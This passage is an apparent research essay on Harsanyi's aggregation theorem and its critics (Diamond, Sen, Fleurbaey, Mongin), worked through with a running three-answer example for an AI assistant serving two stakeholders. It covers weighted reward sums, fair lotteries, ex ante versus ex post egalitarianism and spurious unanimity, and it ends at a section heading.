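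A commenter replied that we learn little from the possibility of a bad choice unless we estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. This is a fair point, since each stakeholder loses only 0.1 from the mistake above. Weighted sums also have a well-known bad case, the "utility monster", whose gains are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. The post's author answered that one can give the monster a small weight. That works, but the result then depends heavily on whoever sets the weights.

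### The frontier of achievable rewards

The case against the coin toss can also be made geometrically. Each policy is a point whose horizontal coordinate is Stakeholder 1's expected reward and whose vertical coordinate is Stakeholder 2's. A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.7, 0.7). A lottery between two policies lies on the line segment between their points, so the achievable points form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the segment between any two of its points. Here the set is the triangle with corners A, B and C.

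The efficient policies lie on the triangle's outer edge, which runs from A to C and from C to B. The coin toss is at (0.5, 0.5), the middle of the side from A to B, and C is above and to the right of it. An uneven toss is also inefficient. One that picks A 90 percent of the time gives the stakeholders 0.9 and 0.1, while a policy that answers A two thirds of the time and C one third gives them 0.9 and 0.23.

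Each choice of weights corresponds to a family of parallel lines, each joining points with the same weighted sum. The sum is largest on the outermost line that still touches the triangle. With equal weights, that line touches the triangle at C. With weight 0.7 on Stakeholder 1, it lies along the edge from A to C, so A, C and every mixture of them tie. Because the feasible set is convex, each efficient point lies on a line with nonnegative weights that touches the set without cutting through it. Every efficient policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum. Conversely, any policy that maximizes a sum with strictly positive weights is efficient.

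We can also use this to determine when a lottery over stakeholders' favorite policies is efficient. If the lottery maximizes some weighted sum, every policy it might draw must maximize the same sum, since an average equals the maximum only when all its terms do. A and B tie only at equal weights, where each scores 0.5. If C is worth 0.7 to both stakeholders, it beats A and B, and the lottery is inefficient. If C is worth 0.4 to both, nothing beats A and B, so the line between them becomes the frontier and the lottery is efficient. A coin toss is also efficient when two equally needy patients need the same donated heart and no compromise is available.

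On a flat stretch of the frontier, though, a weighted sum can't pick out the even split. A commenter on the CEV post imagines one agent that wants most of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants most of it turned into staples. If they fought, each would have a 30 percent chance of winning, so neither would accept an AI that offered less. A 50–50 lottery would satisfy both. But an AI that maximizes a weighted sum gives one of them everything or, at equal weights, is indifferent between all lotteries, including lopsided ones. Both agents would agree in advance to toss a coin to decide which objective to build into the AI, but the fair division would then come from the coin toss and not from the AI's objective.

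The argument also depends on policies being able to randomize. Suppose the system must always give the same answer and C is worth 0.4 to each stakeholder. C is then efficient among the three, because neither A nor B is better for both stakeholders. But A or B has a higher weighted sum than C whatever the weights. Designers who rule out lotteries and want compromises like C need something other than a weighted sum.

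### Rewards that accumulate over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent normally receives a Markovian reward for each action, which depends only on the current situation and that action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for this setting. The theorem applies to rules that rank all policies using each policy's expected rewards under several reward functions. If any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

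Their result doesn't follow from Harsanyi's, which assumes finitely many outcomes and compares all possible lotteries over them. An agent can have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those histories. Skalse and Abate show that several natural rules fail the test except in degenerate cases:

- maximizing the lowest of the stakeholders' expected rewards;
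- putting one stakeholder strictly first and using the others only to break ties;
- counting how many stakeholders reach a threshold;
- maximizing one stakeholder's reward once another's reaches a minimum.

The theorem applies to the whole ranking of policies, and it implies much less if designers care only about the best policy. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. In the running example, maximizing the lower expected reward and maximizing the average both lead to "always C". Skalse and Abate focus on rankings because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

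Weighted sums run into trouble when stakeholders discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, and its value falls by only 10 percent with each day of delay. Adding the two gives these totals:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
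| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. The calculation comes out the same tomorrow, so the agent keeps playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. A household robot that serves a couple could behave the same way, with the two partners in place of work and play. Pitis sees no reason to assume that partners discount the future equally.

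This happens because the relative weights change with time. In today's plan, the value of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, with each day of delay. An agent that sticks to the plan must therefore weight work 1.8 times as heavily tomorrow and about 357 times as heavily in ten days. A fixed Markovian reward can't do this because it doesn't depend on how much time has passed. Pitis proves that no aggregation method can satisfy all the conditions if society's preferences must also be consistent over time, give every individual some influence, and accommodate any combination of discount rates.

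To solve this problem, Pitis lets the reward depend on the past, which takes one additional parameter per objective. In the example, the agent then plays for one day and works from the next. However, the more patient stakeholder's preferences gradually come to dominate, and Pitis also explores giving up some consistency to treat later generations more fairly. None of this favors merging after optimization, because the total value of a plan is still a weighted sum. The problem also doesn't arise when a system gives a single answer to a prompt.

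### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With a weight above 0.7 on Stakeholder 1, the best policy in the running example is "always A", which gives Stakeholder 2 nothing. So Harsanyi's premises rule out a coin toss that treats both stakeholders alike but allow a system that nearly always sides with one of them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, otherwise defends Harsanyi but accepts the criticism that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

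Rescaling a stakeholder's utilities has the same effect as changing their weight, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the utilities are on a common scale, and finding that scale is a separate problem.

D'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, derive equal weights in two steps. They first consider every permissible rescaling of people's utility numbers, rather than one fixed set, and require society to treat the same numbers the same way wherever they occur. This keeps the weights from varying with the numbers chosen. They then add anonymity, the condition that society is indifferent if people swap utility levels, which makes the weights equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach a similar result from the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Both results assume that one person's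 level can meaningfully equal another's, so the equal weights come from an added ethical premise about comparing people, not from Harsanyi's original three premises.

People may also be unable to rank every pair of lotteries, contrary to the completeness axiom. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent such a person by a set of utility functions. The person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. They require that if no individual finds X at least as good as Y, society doesn't either. They also assume that everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way. They then prove that for any choice of one utility function from each person's set, society must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the chosen functions.

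Suppose both stakeholders are unsure whether C is worth 0.4 or 0.7. With equal weights, one of society's utility functions assigns the coin toss a higher value than C and another assigns it a lower value, so society has no settled preference between them. Weighted sums can still represent society's preferences without the completeness axiom, but there may be many of them, and an AI that has to answer needs some further way to choose.

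### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians add up welfare, meaning how well each person's life goes, but Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries, so they also reflect how people feel about risk. C might have a utility of 0.7 for Stakeholder 1 because it is nearly as good for them as A, or because they dislike gambling.

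Suppose each stakeholder's utility is the square root of their welfare. C gives each stakeholder a utility of 0.7, which corresponds to a welfare of 0.49. C therefore has the highest total utility, 1.4 against 1 for A or B. But its total welfare is only 0.98, also against 1, so a classical utilitarian would choose A or B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that summing utilities like these amounts to prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

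Weymark added that the sum is partly an artifact of how utilities are represented. Squaring a person's utilities, if none is negative, keeps their preferences in the same order. A formula for society that uses the squared numbers can then rank everything as before without being a plain sum. Expected-utility theory makes one family of numbers convenient for calculation, but the axioms don't imply that those numbers measure welfare.

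Fleurbaey and Mongin answer both points by starting from an independent measure of welfare. They assume a utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, and ask whether that ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. In the square-root example it can't. Total welfare ranks A and B equally, and both above C, so by independence a coin toss between A and B must also rank above C. But both stakeholders prefer C to the coin toss. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that when people's welfare can vary independently enough, the extension is possible only if each person's welfare is a linear function of their utility. Any society that meets Harsanyi's conditions then maximizes a weighted sum of welfare.

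They see two ways to resist. A utilitarian could deny that the conditions apply to utilitarian rankings of lotteries, but they think no utilitarian would. Or one could reject the conditions themselves, an objection they take much more seriously.

Greaves argues instead that the dispute is about words. On this view, nobody before decision theory had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, much as "twice the size" is ambiguous for boxes until someone specifies height or volume. Harsanyi was therefore free to use lotteries to settle it. This argument is less persuasive to anyone who thinks they can judge the size of a gain without thinking about gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also note that equating the two measures has the awkward consequence that staking one's well-being on a double-or-nothing coin toss would always be as good as keeping what one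 has.

Sen's objection bears on whether Harsanyi's sum should be called utilitarian, but it has limited practical force for designers. A system that maximized expected total welfare in the square-root example would choose the coin toss over C, even though both stakeholders prefer C. A designer could defend that choice by arguing that people's risk aversion shouldn't count, but would then have to give up the ex ante Pareto principle.

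The objection is stronger for learned rewards. In the model of choice that Aouad and colleagues use, which is also the usual one in RLHF, the probability that someone picks one answer over another depends on the difference between the two answers' utilities. The fitted utilities therefore reflect how consistently people choose between answers, and the data include no choices between lotteries. Even if these utilities rank the answers correctly, they may space them differently from Harsanyi's utilities. If a reward model scored C at 0.49 for both stakeholders, the average would favor A, B or the coin toss over C, although both stakeholders prefer C to the coin toss. Harsanyi's theorem justifies adding utilities only on scales that correctly predict choices under risk, so a developer who cites it for averaging rewards needs evidence that the rewards are on such scales.

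The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting beliefs raise a separate problem.

### Ranking policies and computing them

Harsanyi's theorem constrains how society ranks policies, not how designers find them, so it counts against merging after optimization only when no weighted sum would choose the result. It doesn't count against the geometric mixture of whole answers, because training on a weighted sum with a KL penalty would produce exactly that policy. It doesn't count against the coin toss between A and B when C is worth 0.4, but it does when C is worth 0.7, because no weighted sum would then choose the coin toss.

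Merging two stakeholders' rewards before optimization does not by itself stop a system from choosing an option that both like less than an alternative. If a designer merges the rewards by taking the lower one for each answer and then trains on the result, the system still picks D over a coin toss that both stakeholders prefer. The theorem specifically supports merging rewards with a weighted sum.

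Checking that each decision is efficient on its own isn't enough either. Suppose the assistant faces the same three options on two prompts and answers A to the first and B to the second. Each answer is efficient for its own prompt, since A is best with a weight of 0.8 on Stakeholder 1 and B is best with a weight of 0.2. But each stakeholder gets a total of 1 over the two prompts, when answering C both times would give each of them 1.4. Taking turns wastes as much as tossing a coin, and the assistant can avoid the waste only by using the same weights for both prompts.

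## Diamond's objection and the fairness of lotteries

With equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem implies that always answering A is exactly as good as tossing a fair coin between A and B. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

Suppose a government has one indivisible good, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. The government can give the good to Ann or toss a coin. One of them gets it either way, so the sum of utilities is the same. But Bob has a chance of getting it only if the government tosses the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. A common response is to draw lots.

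This is the running example without C. When C is worth 0.7 to each stakeholder, choosing it treats them equally and gives each more than the coin toss does, so C is the best choice for both fairness and total reward. Diamond's objection matters when there is no compromise or the best one is poor.

Diamond objects to the independence axiom, which Harsanyi applies to society as well as to individuals. (The sure-thing principle is its counterpart for choices without known probabilities.) Getting A for certain is the same as getting A whether a coin lands heads or tails. If society is indifferent between A and B, independence implies that replacing A with B on tails makes the prospect neither better nor worse. A coin toss between A and B is therefore exactly as good as A for certain.

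Weakening independence slightly wouldn't remove the conflict, because Bradley and Stefánsson trace it to a weaker condition, State Dominance. This condition implies that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state of the world. Whether a coin lands heads or tails, one person gets the good and the other doesn't, so the condition implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving the good to Ann. The Pareto principle doesn't favor either option, since Ann would prefer to get the good for certain and Bob would prefer the toss.

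### Harsanyi's defense

Harsanyi (1978) stood by his position, arguing in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* that the axioms of expected utility are inescapable for policy decisions. On this view, someone who loses a lottery gains nothing from having had a chance to win. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, likewise holds that equalizing people's prospects has no value in itself. Anyone who shares Diamond's intuition will deny this, so progress on the disagreement requires a more specific argument.

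*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) sets out and answers Harsanyi's reply to Diamond. Harsanyi argued that nature has already held a lottery by giving people different genes and life histories, and asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. Suppose one of two people must go to war, and the only difference between them is that one has green eyes and the other blue. A rule that drafts the green-eyed person is also random when viewed from before birth.

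Epstein and Segal agree that artificial randomness is no better than natural randomness. If a natural lottery has already settled who has the stronger claim, a second lottery would be unfair, but if society is still indifferent about whom to draft, an even lottery is better than choosing either person outright. Their theory doesn't determine which of these situations holds, so a designer can't use it to decide whether siding with whoever opened their account first already counts as a fair draw.

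Epstein and Segal also turn the argument against Harsanyi. Imagine that organ transplants carried no risk or cost. When someone's kidney failed, society could leave things as they were or force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap kidneys with the patient. Total utility is the same either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. On their view, the illness was itself the lottery and the forced swap makes things worse, which is surely closer to what most people think.

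Lotteries also protect against favoritism, whether or not chances are valuable. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else guards against partiality. Similarly, when an AI system must side with someone, whoever writes the tie-breaking rule may favor their own group, and a draw that outsiders can check makes this harder. Even someone who agrees with Eyal could want a lottery for this reason.

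### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to keep the axioms and still prefer the coin toss. Losing a fair draw is a different experience from being passed over, so the description of an outcome should include how it came about. Suppose being passed over lowers a stakeholder's utility by 0.1. The utilities then add up to 0.9 under "Always A" and 1 under the coin toss, so the coin toss ranks higher on a plain sum.

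The size of the penalty for being passed over matters once the options are slightly unequal. If B is worth only 0.95 to Stakeholder 2, the coin toss has an expected total of 0.975, which is better than "always A" if the penalty is 0.1 but worse if it is 0.01. Fairness alone can't settle the matter. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that equal claimants have been treated with perfect fairness even if they all get nothing, so an answer worth zero to both stakeholders would be perfectly fair. Broome (1984) also argues in *Selecting people randomly* that a utilitarian account of random selection is inadequate, so adding a number to the sum may not capture what fairness requires.

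Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but they question whether anyone can redescribe them to fit Diamond's judgment without contradiction. Harsanyi's theorem covers every possible lottery over outcomes. If "Ann wins a fair draw" is an outcome, one of those lotteries makes it certain, and a draw that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. Redescription also risks emptying the axioms of content, because a sufficiently detailed description can make any preference consistent with them.

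The proposal also has a practical problem for language models, because a reward model scores the text of an answer, and the text of A is the same whether a coin or a fixed rule selected it. To penalize unfairness, designers would have to make the reward depend on the policy's probability of giving each answer. They would then in effect be using a function of each stakeholder's expected reward instead of averaging fixed scores.

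Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to say that chances themselves are valuable, and that a 50 percent chance of a kidney can be worth more than half as much as a kidney. If a 50 percent chance of their favorite were worth 0.6 to each stakeholder, the coin toss would total 1.2 and beat "always A". It still wouldn't beat C, because a stakeholder who finds C exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of their favorite must prefer C to a 50 percent chance, however they value chances.

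### Two places for a non-linear function

Designers who dislike inequality can replace the sum with a function in which each additional unit of reward counts for less, such as the square root. They can apply it to each stakeholder's expected utility or to the utilities in each outcome:

- ex ante: √E[u₁] + √E[u₂]
- ex post: E[√u₁ + √u₂]

Here E stands for the expected value. Fleurbaey calls the corresponding positions ex ante and ex post egalitarianism. In the running example they give these scores:

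| Policy | Sum of expected utilities | Square roots, ex ante | Square roots, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Always C, worth 0.7 to each | 1.4 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Always C, if worth only 0.4 to each | 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Under the coin toss, each stakeholder expects 0.5, so the ex ante score is the sum of two square roots of 0.71 each, or 1.41. The ex post calculation takes the square roots after the coin lands, when one stakeholder has 1 and the other has 0. The score is then 1 whichever side comes up, so the lottery scores no higher than "always A". Bradley and Stefánsson note that Diamond's judgment is incompatible with any theory that values each outcome without regard to its chance and only then combines the values.

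Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, point out that ex ante and ex post criteria are compatible in Harsanyi's setting, where everyone has the same probabilities. Everyone also agrees on the probabilities for a fair coin, so the gap between 1.41 and 1 comes entirely from the square root. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that a linearity condition, together with Pareto optimality, leaves only utilitarian rules. The condition concerns whether assessing welfare before chance resolves, rather than after, makes a difference. Designers who want a curved function therefore have to decide when to apply it.

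Epstein and Segal's alternative to Harsanyi's theorem belongs on the ex ante side. They keep the Pareto principle and replace independence with two conditions:

- Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between two options and some people prefer one while others prefer the other, an even lottery between them is better than either.
- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between two options, a lottery that gives them one third and two thirds is as good as one that gives them two thirds and one third.

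Together with continuity, these imply that society ranks policies by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people whom society treats alike, with U₁ and U₂ as their expected utilities, one such function is

a(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂,

where a is at least 0 and less than 1. At a = 1 it would be the square of the plain sum and would rank everything as the sum does, so a smaller a means more concern for equality. With a = 0.5, "always A" scores 0.5, the coin toss 0.75 and C, at 0.7 each, 1.47. The sum of square roots isn't in this family because it violates mixture symmetry for some pairs of options. That hardly matters in practice, since Epstein and Segal say that any function with this kind of curvature can build in a concern for fair chances. Like the square root, though, their formula assumes that the stakeholders' utilities are on a common scale with a meaningful zero.

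### Fleurbaey's ex post view

The two approaches disagree when C is worth between 0.25 and 0.5 to each stakeholder, and both look bad in that range. If C is worth 0.4, the ex ante function ranks the coin toss above C, 1.41 to 1.26. But once the coin has landed, the same function scores the result at 1, whichever side comes up. Society would be choosing an option that is certain to lead to a lower score than C.

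Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, regards this as irrational and gives a larger example. Suppose climate change will either benefit high latitudes and harm low ones or do the reverse, and either outcome will make the distribution of well-being much worse. If nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected well-being may be unchanged, and the change is then harmless by ex ante egalitarian standards. Fleurbaey argues that if a being who knew the future and shared our values would choose the same option whatever the outcome, we should choose it too.

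The ex post function avoids this by choosing C, but it overrides both stakeholders' preference for the coin, as the rule of protecting whoever ends up worse off did. This is the result of following Harsanyi's advice to anyone who found the sum too tolerant of inequality, which was to give up the Pareto premise and keep the axioms of expected utility. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), among others, favor the ex post approach in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. Its defenders can argue that people's expectations don't include the inequality that will follow.

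That defense fails when there is no inequality. Suppose a coin toss gives both stakeholders 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while the alternative gives each of them 0.4 for certain. Both prefer the gamble, and they will fare equally whatever happens, but the ex post function scores the gamble at 1 and the certain option at 1.26. Because the function penalizes inequality, it also penalizes risk, even though neither stakeholder is risk-averse.

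Fleurbaey repairs this by converting each outcome into an equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then taking the expected value. With square roots and two people, that level is

((√u₁ + √u₂)/2)².

The shared gamble now scores 0.5 and beats 0.4, as both stakeholders want. Fleurbaey proves that a ranking must order options by the expected value of some such equivalent if it never prefers an option that is certain to turn out worse, and if it respects unanimous preferences both when there is no risk and when everyone shares the same fate.

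This rule gives "always A" and the coin toss between A and B the same score, 0.25, so it doesn't reward Diamond's lottery. Fleurbaey answers that the utilities should already include everything relevant, including whether someone had a fair chance. That leads back to Broome's treatment of the problem. The rule also still ranks C, at 0.4, above a coin toss that both stakeholders prefer to C.

The rule also has a practical drawback, because its choice can depend on how well off bystanders are. Suppose Stakeholder 1 must choose between a certain 0.4 and an even chance of 1 or 0, and the decision doesn't affect Stakeholder 2. The gamble scores higher (0.125 to 0.1) if Stakeholder 2 has 0, but the certain option scores higher (0.67 to 0.63) if Stakeholder 2 has 1. A system using this rule would therefore need to know how well off everyone is, including people its decision can't affect. Fleurbaey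 raises the same difficulty about past generations, whose welfare would bear on decisions about the future.

### Flipping again

If someone would rather toss a coin than give the good to Ann, and the coin lands in Ann's favor, they again face a choice between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin. The same preference seems to favor another toss. If that reasoning still applied after every toss, nobody would ever get the good.

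Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replies that the charge of inconsistency against people who reject independence assumes consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen (quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, 1990). Consequentialism is close to independence applied over time, so it isn't a neutral basis for defending independence.

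Epstein and Segal think the reply is even stronger for society than for individuals, because a process can hardly be fair if its result doesn't count. They evaluate the whole plan, including the part that chance has ruled out. If a plan's score is the sum of the square roots of each person's chance of winning, one toss scores 1.41. A plan to toss again only if Ann wins would give Ann a one-in-four chance and Bob three in four, which scores 1.37. Tossing again whatever the result would keep the chances even and gain nothing, so the first result should stand.

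To behave this way, a decision-maker has to remember the draw. Epstein and Segal give an example in which two people share one unit of health and two units of money. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and both units of money together are worth 3. Society maximizes the product of expected utilities, and the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and split the money. After the toss, a planner who applied the same formula again would give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. A planner who counts the loser's earlier chance of winning keeps the even split.

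An assistant without a record of past draws would behave like the forgetful planner. Suppose it picks A or B with equal probability each time someone asks, and Stakeholder 2, who prefers B, can ask once more if the first draw is A. The chance of B rises to 75 percent, and with unlimited retries Stakeholder 2 nearly always gets B. Designers can prevent this by drawing once for each decision and storing the result.

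In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend sticking to the result of the draw on the grounds that chances themselves have value. Giving Ann the good after Bob has had an even chance of getting it is different from giving it to her without a draw, even though the remaining possibilities are the same. Consequentialism doesn't account for that difference, so a rational agent who cares about chances can reject it in this case.

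People do not always accept a lottery's result. *When Fairness Isn't Fair* reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects divided lottery tickets between two households. They could give one household all ten blue tickets so that both had an even chance of the prize. On learning that the winning ticket was blue, most preferred to divide the blue tickets equally, which is equivalent to flipping again. To test whether this was a lapse, the researchers examined subjects' plans and their demand for commitment, and the results strongly supported a consistent preference that isn't consequentialist. Epstein and Segal's rule is coherent, but many people's sense of fairness follows a different rule, so stakeholders may object when a system refuses to draw again.

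### One objective can call for a lottery

Diamond's objection gives designers a reason to randomize when they can't find a good compromise, but not to optimize a separate policy for each stakeholder. They can put the ex ante square roots into one objective and search over all policies, including random ones. If C is worth 0.7 to each stakeholder, the search returns "always C". If C is worth 0.4, it returns an even coin toss between A and B. A lottery over separately optimized policies gives the coin toss in both cases.

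The merged objective also selects the even split, which a weighted sum can't do when A and B tie. The designers therefore no longer need a coin toss outside the AI's objective.

If each answer has a fixed score, ordinary training can't reach this result, because no lottery can beat the best single answer. Developers would have to adjust the stakeholders' weights during training. Each weight would be the slope of √U, which is 1/(2√U), so a stakeholder with a low expected reward gets a high weight. If the policy currently answers A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, Stakeholder 2's reward gets three times the weight of Stakeholder 1's, and training shifts probability toward B until the two are even. Applying the square root to each answer's score inside the reward model would instead produce the ex post rule, under which A, B and the coin toss tie.

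A KL penalty also makes policies random, but the odds come from the reference model. With C at 0.4, equal weights, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, training on the plain average gives A and B 42 percent each. If the reference model is twice as likely to output A as B, the trained policy is too. If the operators then set the system to give its most probable answer, it always outputs A. Designers who want a fair lottery have to specify one and check that the deployed system still uses it.

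### One draw, many draws or turns

Ann and Bob's good can be given away only once, but an assistant may face the same conflict every day. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Welfarist Control Design* that automated systems for allocating things like water and electricity make repeated decisions, so they can distribute welfare over time as well as between people.

Suppose two queries arrive, each with only A and B as possible answers. The system could draw once and side with the winner both times, draw separately for each query, or alternate. Here the square root applies to each stakeholder's average reward over the two queries:

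| Method | Square roots, ex ante | Square roots, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for both queries | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| A separate draw for each query | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Taking turns | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Each stakeholder expects an average of 0.5 under all three methods, so the ex ante function scores them equally. The ex post function ranks taking turns highest because nobody ends up with nothing. People who see no value in an unrealized chance can therefore object to a system that always sides with Stakeholder 1. Separate draws do nearly as well as taking turns when there are many queries. With 100 queries, there is about a 96 percent chance that each stakeholder wins between 40 and 60.

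Taking turns is predictable, though, so a stakeholder could save an important question for their own turn. A single draw makes more sense when decisions have to fit together, like the steps of a plan, since following one person's plan on Monday and another's on Tuesday may achieve neither. Whichever method the designers choose, they should use it only where no better compromise exists.

Mechanical alternation also doesn't account for how much each query matters to each stakeholder. Suppose getting their way on the first query is worth 0.9 to Stakeholder 1 and 0.3 to Stakeholder 2, and the values are reversed for the second query. Taking turns gives each of them 0.9 if Stakeholder 1 goes first and 0.3 if Stakeholder 2 does. Separate draws for each query give each an expected 0.6. Optimizing one merged objective over both queries finds the better order because the objective includes how much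 each query is worth to each stakeholder.

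## Spurious unanimity when stakeholders hold different beliefs

Everyone agrees on the odds of a fair coin, so when both stakeholders prefer a coin toss to a poor compromise, neither is mistaken about their chances. But most decisions depend on events with no agreed odds. Two people can then favor the same option because they expect different things from it, and their expectations cannot both be right.

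Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel that will kill one of them. Either can back down, but both prefer to fight because each is confident of winning.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which dates from 1997, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modernizing neighbor. One group in the poor country wants the old way of life to end and expects the neighbor's products and techniques to end it. The other group loves the old way of life and expects it to survive, because the country is too small to interest the neighbor's businesses. Both groups want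 the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organization no reason to pay for it.

### A bet that both sides want

Suppose Ann gives some event a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. A proposed policy has these effects on their utilities, compared with doing nothing:

| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| The event does not happen | −2 | 1 | −1 |
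| What each expects | 0.7 | 0.7 | |

Ann believes there is a 90% chance that she will gain 1 from the policy and a 10% chance that she will lose 2, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Bob gains 1 if Ann loses and loses 2 if she gains, but he assigns the opposite probabilities, so he also expects to gain 0.7. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore favors the policy, although one of them is certain to lose twice as much as the other gains.

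A system that adds up utilities with equal weights, or with any weight on Ann between one third and two thirds, rejects the policy whatever probability it assigns to the event. To accept the policy, a system must put more than two thirds of the weight on one person and also assign the event a probability close to that person's forecast.

Mongin rejects defending the policy on the grounds that people are entitled to act on their own forecasts. He argues that a bare preference gives an outside decision-maker no reason to act. The reasons behind the preference might, but here they conflict. The decision-maker may still build the bridge, but only by siding with one group's reasons, so the unanimous preference does not help justify the decision.

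Mongin extends this argument to cases without any uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect so much that they put up with the second, and sentimentalists do the reverse. Mongin denies that their agreement should bind anyone. This version is much less persuasive, because both groups will get what they expect and will still be glad of it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, limit the objection to differences in belief. If one person trades bananas for another's apples, both gain, since tastes cannot be wrong. If two people bet on the price of oil because one thinks the probability that it will exceed $100 is two thirds and the other thinks it is one third, at least one of them is mistaken.

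Spurious agreement can arise from smaller differences in belief than Ann and Bob's. Suppose Ann instead thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 60 percent and Bob thinks it is 55 percent. Both think rain is more likely than not, but they fall on opposite sides of 50 percent for a narrower event, that it rains and a random number from 1 to 100 is 87 or below. Ann gives this event a probability of 52.2 percent and Bob gives it 47.9 percent. If Ann prefers answer A and Bob prefers answer B, both would rather have "A if the event happens, B otherwise" than the reverse. Mongin proves that two people who obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty have infinitely many agreements of this kind if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

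### The impossibility theorems

Harsanyi's theorem avoids spurious unanimity by assuming that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Without that assumption, a group generally can't both respect unanimous preferences and maximize expected utility unless it lets one member dominate.

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group that derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. The group must adopt any belief that all members share, and its choices must be Pareto efficient by the members' own expectations. The only way to merge beliefs that meets these conditions is to adopt one member's beliefs in full.

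Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 that doesn't assume a particular way of forming the group's beliefs and values. As Mongin restates it, if the group follows the same axioms as its members and prefers whatever they all strictly prefer, then under some technical conditions its probabilities or its utilities must be those of a single member. If the group must also adopt any preference that some members share when the rest are indifferent, no group preferences satisfy all the conditions.

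Gambles that affect only one person make the conflict easy to see. Suppose Ann gains 1 from a gamble if the event happens and loses 2 if it doesn't, and Bob is unaffected. Ann wants the gamble and Bob doesn't mind, so society must accept it. Society must likewise accept any other gamble that affects only Ann if she expects to gain from it, and refuse it if she expects to lose. If Ann has any weight, society's probability for the event must therefore be 0.9. By the same reasoning, if Bob has any weight, it must be 0.1. Society can't hold both beliefs, so it must give either Ann or Bob a weight of zero.

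Averaging the two forecasts doesn't help. At the averaged probability of 0.5, Ann's private gamble has an expected loss of 0.5, so society rejects it, although Ann expects to gain 0.7 and nobody else has anything at stake.

According to Mongin, most writers would resolve this conflict by keeping the axioms of expected utility and weakening the Pareto principle. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe a few who instead keep the full Pareto principle and accept that society's choices will no longer maximize expected utility under any single set of beliefs.

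### Counting only agreements on shared beliefs

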